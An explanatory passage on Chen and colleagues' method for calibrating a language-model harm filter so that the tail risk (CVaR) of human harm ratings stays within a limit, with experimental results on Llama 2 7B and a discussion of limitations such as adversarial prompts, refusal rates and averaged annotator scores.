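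1. Draw a sample of prompts, generate several candidate answers to each, and have people rate the harm of every candidate.
2. For each possible threshold, keep only the candidates that the automated scorer rates below it, and record the worst human rating among those left for each prompt.
3. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold at which this total, and the total at every stricter threshold, stays within the limit.

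In use, the system generates answers until one passes the filter, or declines to answer. Because step 2 uses the worst candidate that passes, the limit holds no matter which passing answer the system returns.

The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the threshold set from the calibration data will keep the CVaR of human harm ratings within the limit. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model or the accuracy of the scorer. In Chen and colleagues' main version, the guarantee is only approximate, but the approximation improves with more calibration prompts. Two alternatives are valid with any number of prompts but need wider margins, so they reject more answers.

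With a poor scorer, the system needs more attempts per prompt but does not become less safe. If the scorer barely agrees with people, the filter must be strict to catch the harmful answers, so it also rejects many harmless ones. The expected number of attempts for a prompt is 1 divided by the chance that an answer passes. If every answer passes on half of the prompts but only 10% pass on the other half, the average is 5.5 attempts, even though 55% of all answers pass.

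Chen and colleagues tested this with 10,000 prompts and answers from Llama 2 7B. They used three scorers whose rankings correlated with simulated human ratings at 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. CVaR on new prompts stayed within the limit, and the cost fell as the correlation rose. The simulated ratings came from Detoxify, a model that detects toxic text, and the scorers were retrained versions of it. Real people may disagree with an automated scorer in less regular ways. Collecting their ratings would also be expensive, because 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 candidates each could require 192,000 ratings, even with one annotator per answer.

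The limit applies to the average harm in the tail, so individual answers can exceed it. If harm runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.25 on the worst 10% allows 2.5% of prompts to receive a maximally harmful answer. The guarantee applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the calibration prompts, so a threshold set on ordinary requests may fail when users try to elicit harmful answers. Because Chen and colleagues treat a refusal as harmless, a system can meet any limit by refusing everything. Evaluators should report the share of refusals and the number of attempts along with the CVaR.

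This guarantee also depends on what the worst case is taken over. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of several annotators' ratings as the human score, so if two of ten people find an answer extremely toxic and the rest see no harm, its score is only 0.2. The method works with any human score, so an evaluator could instead calibrate on the harm rating from the worst-affected group. That would require enough ratings from every group on every candidate answer.
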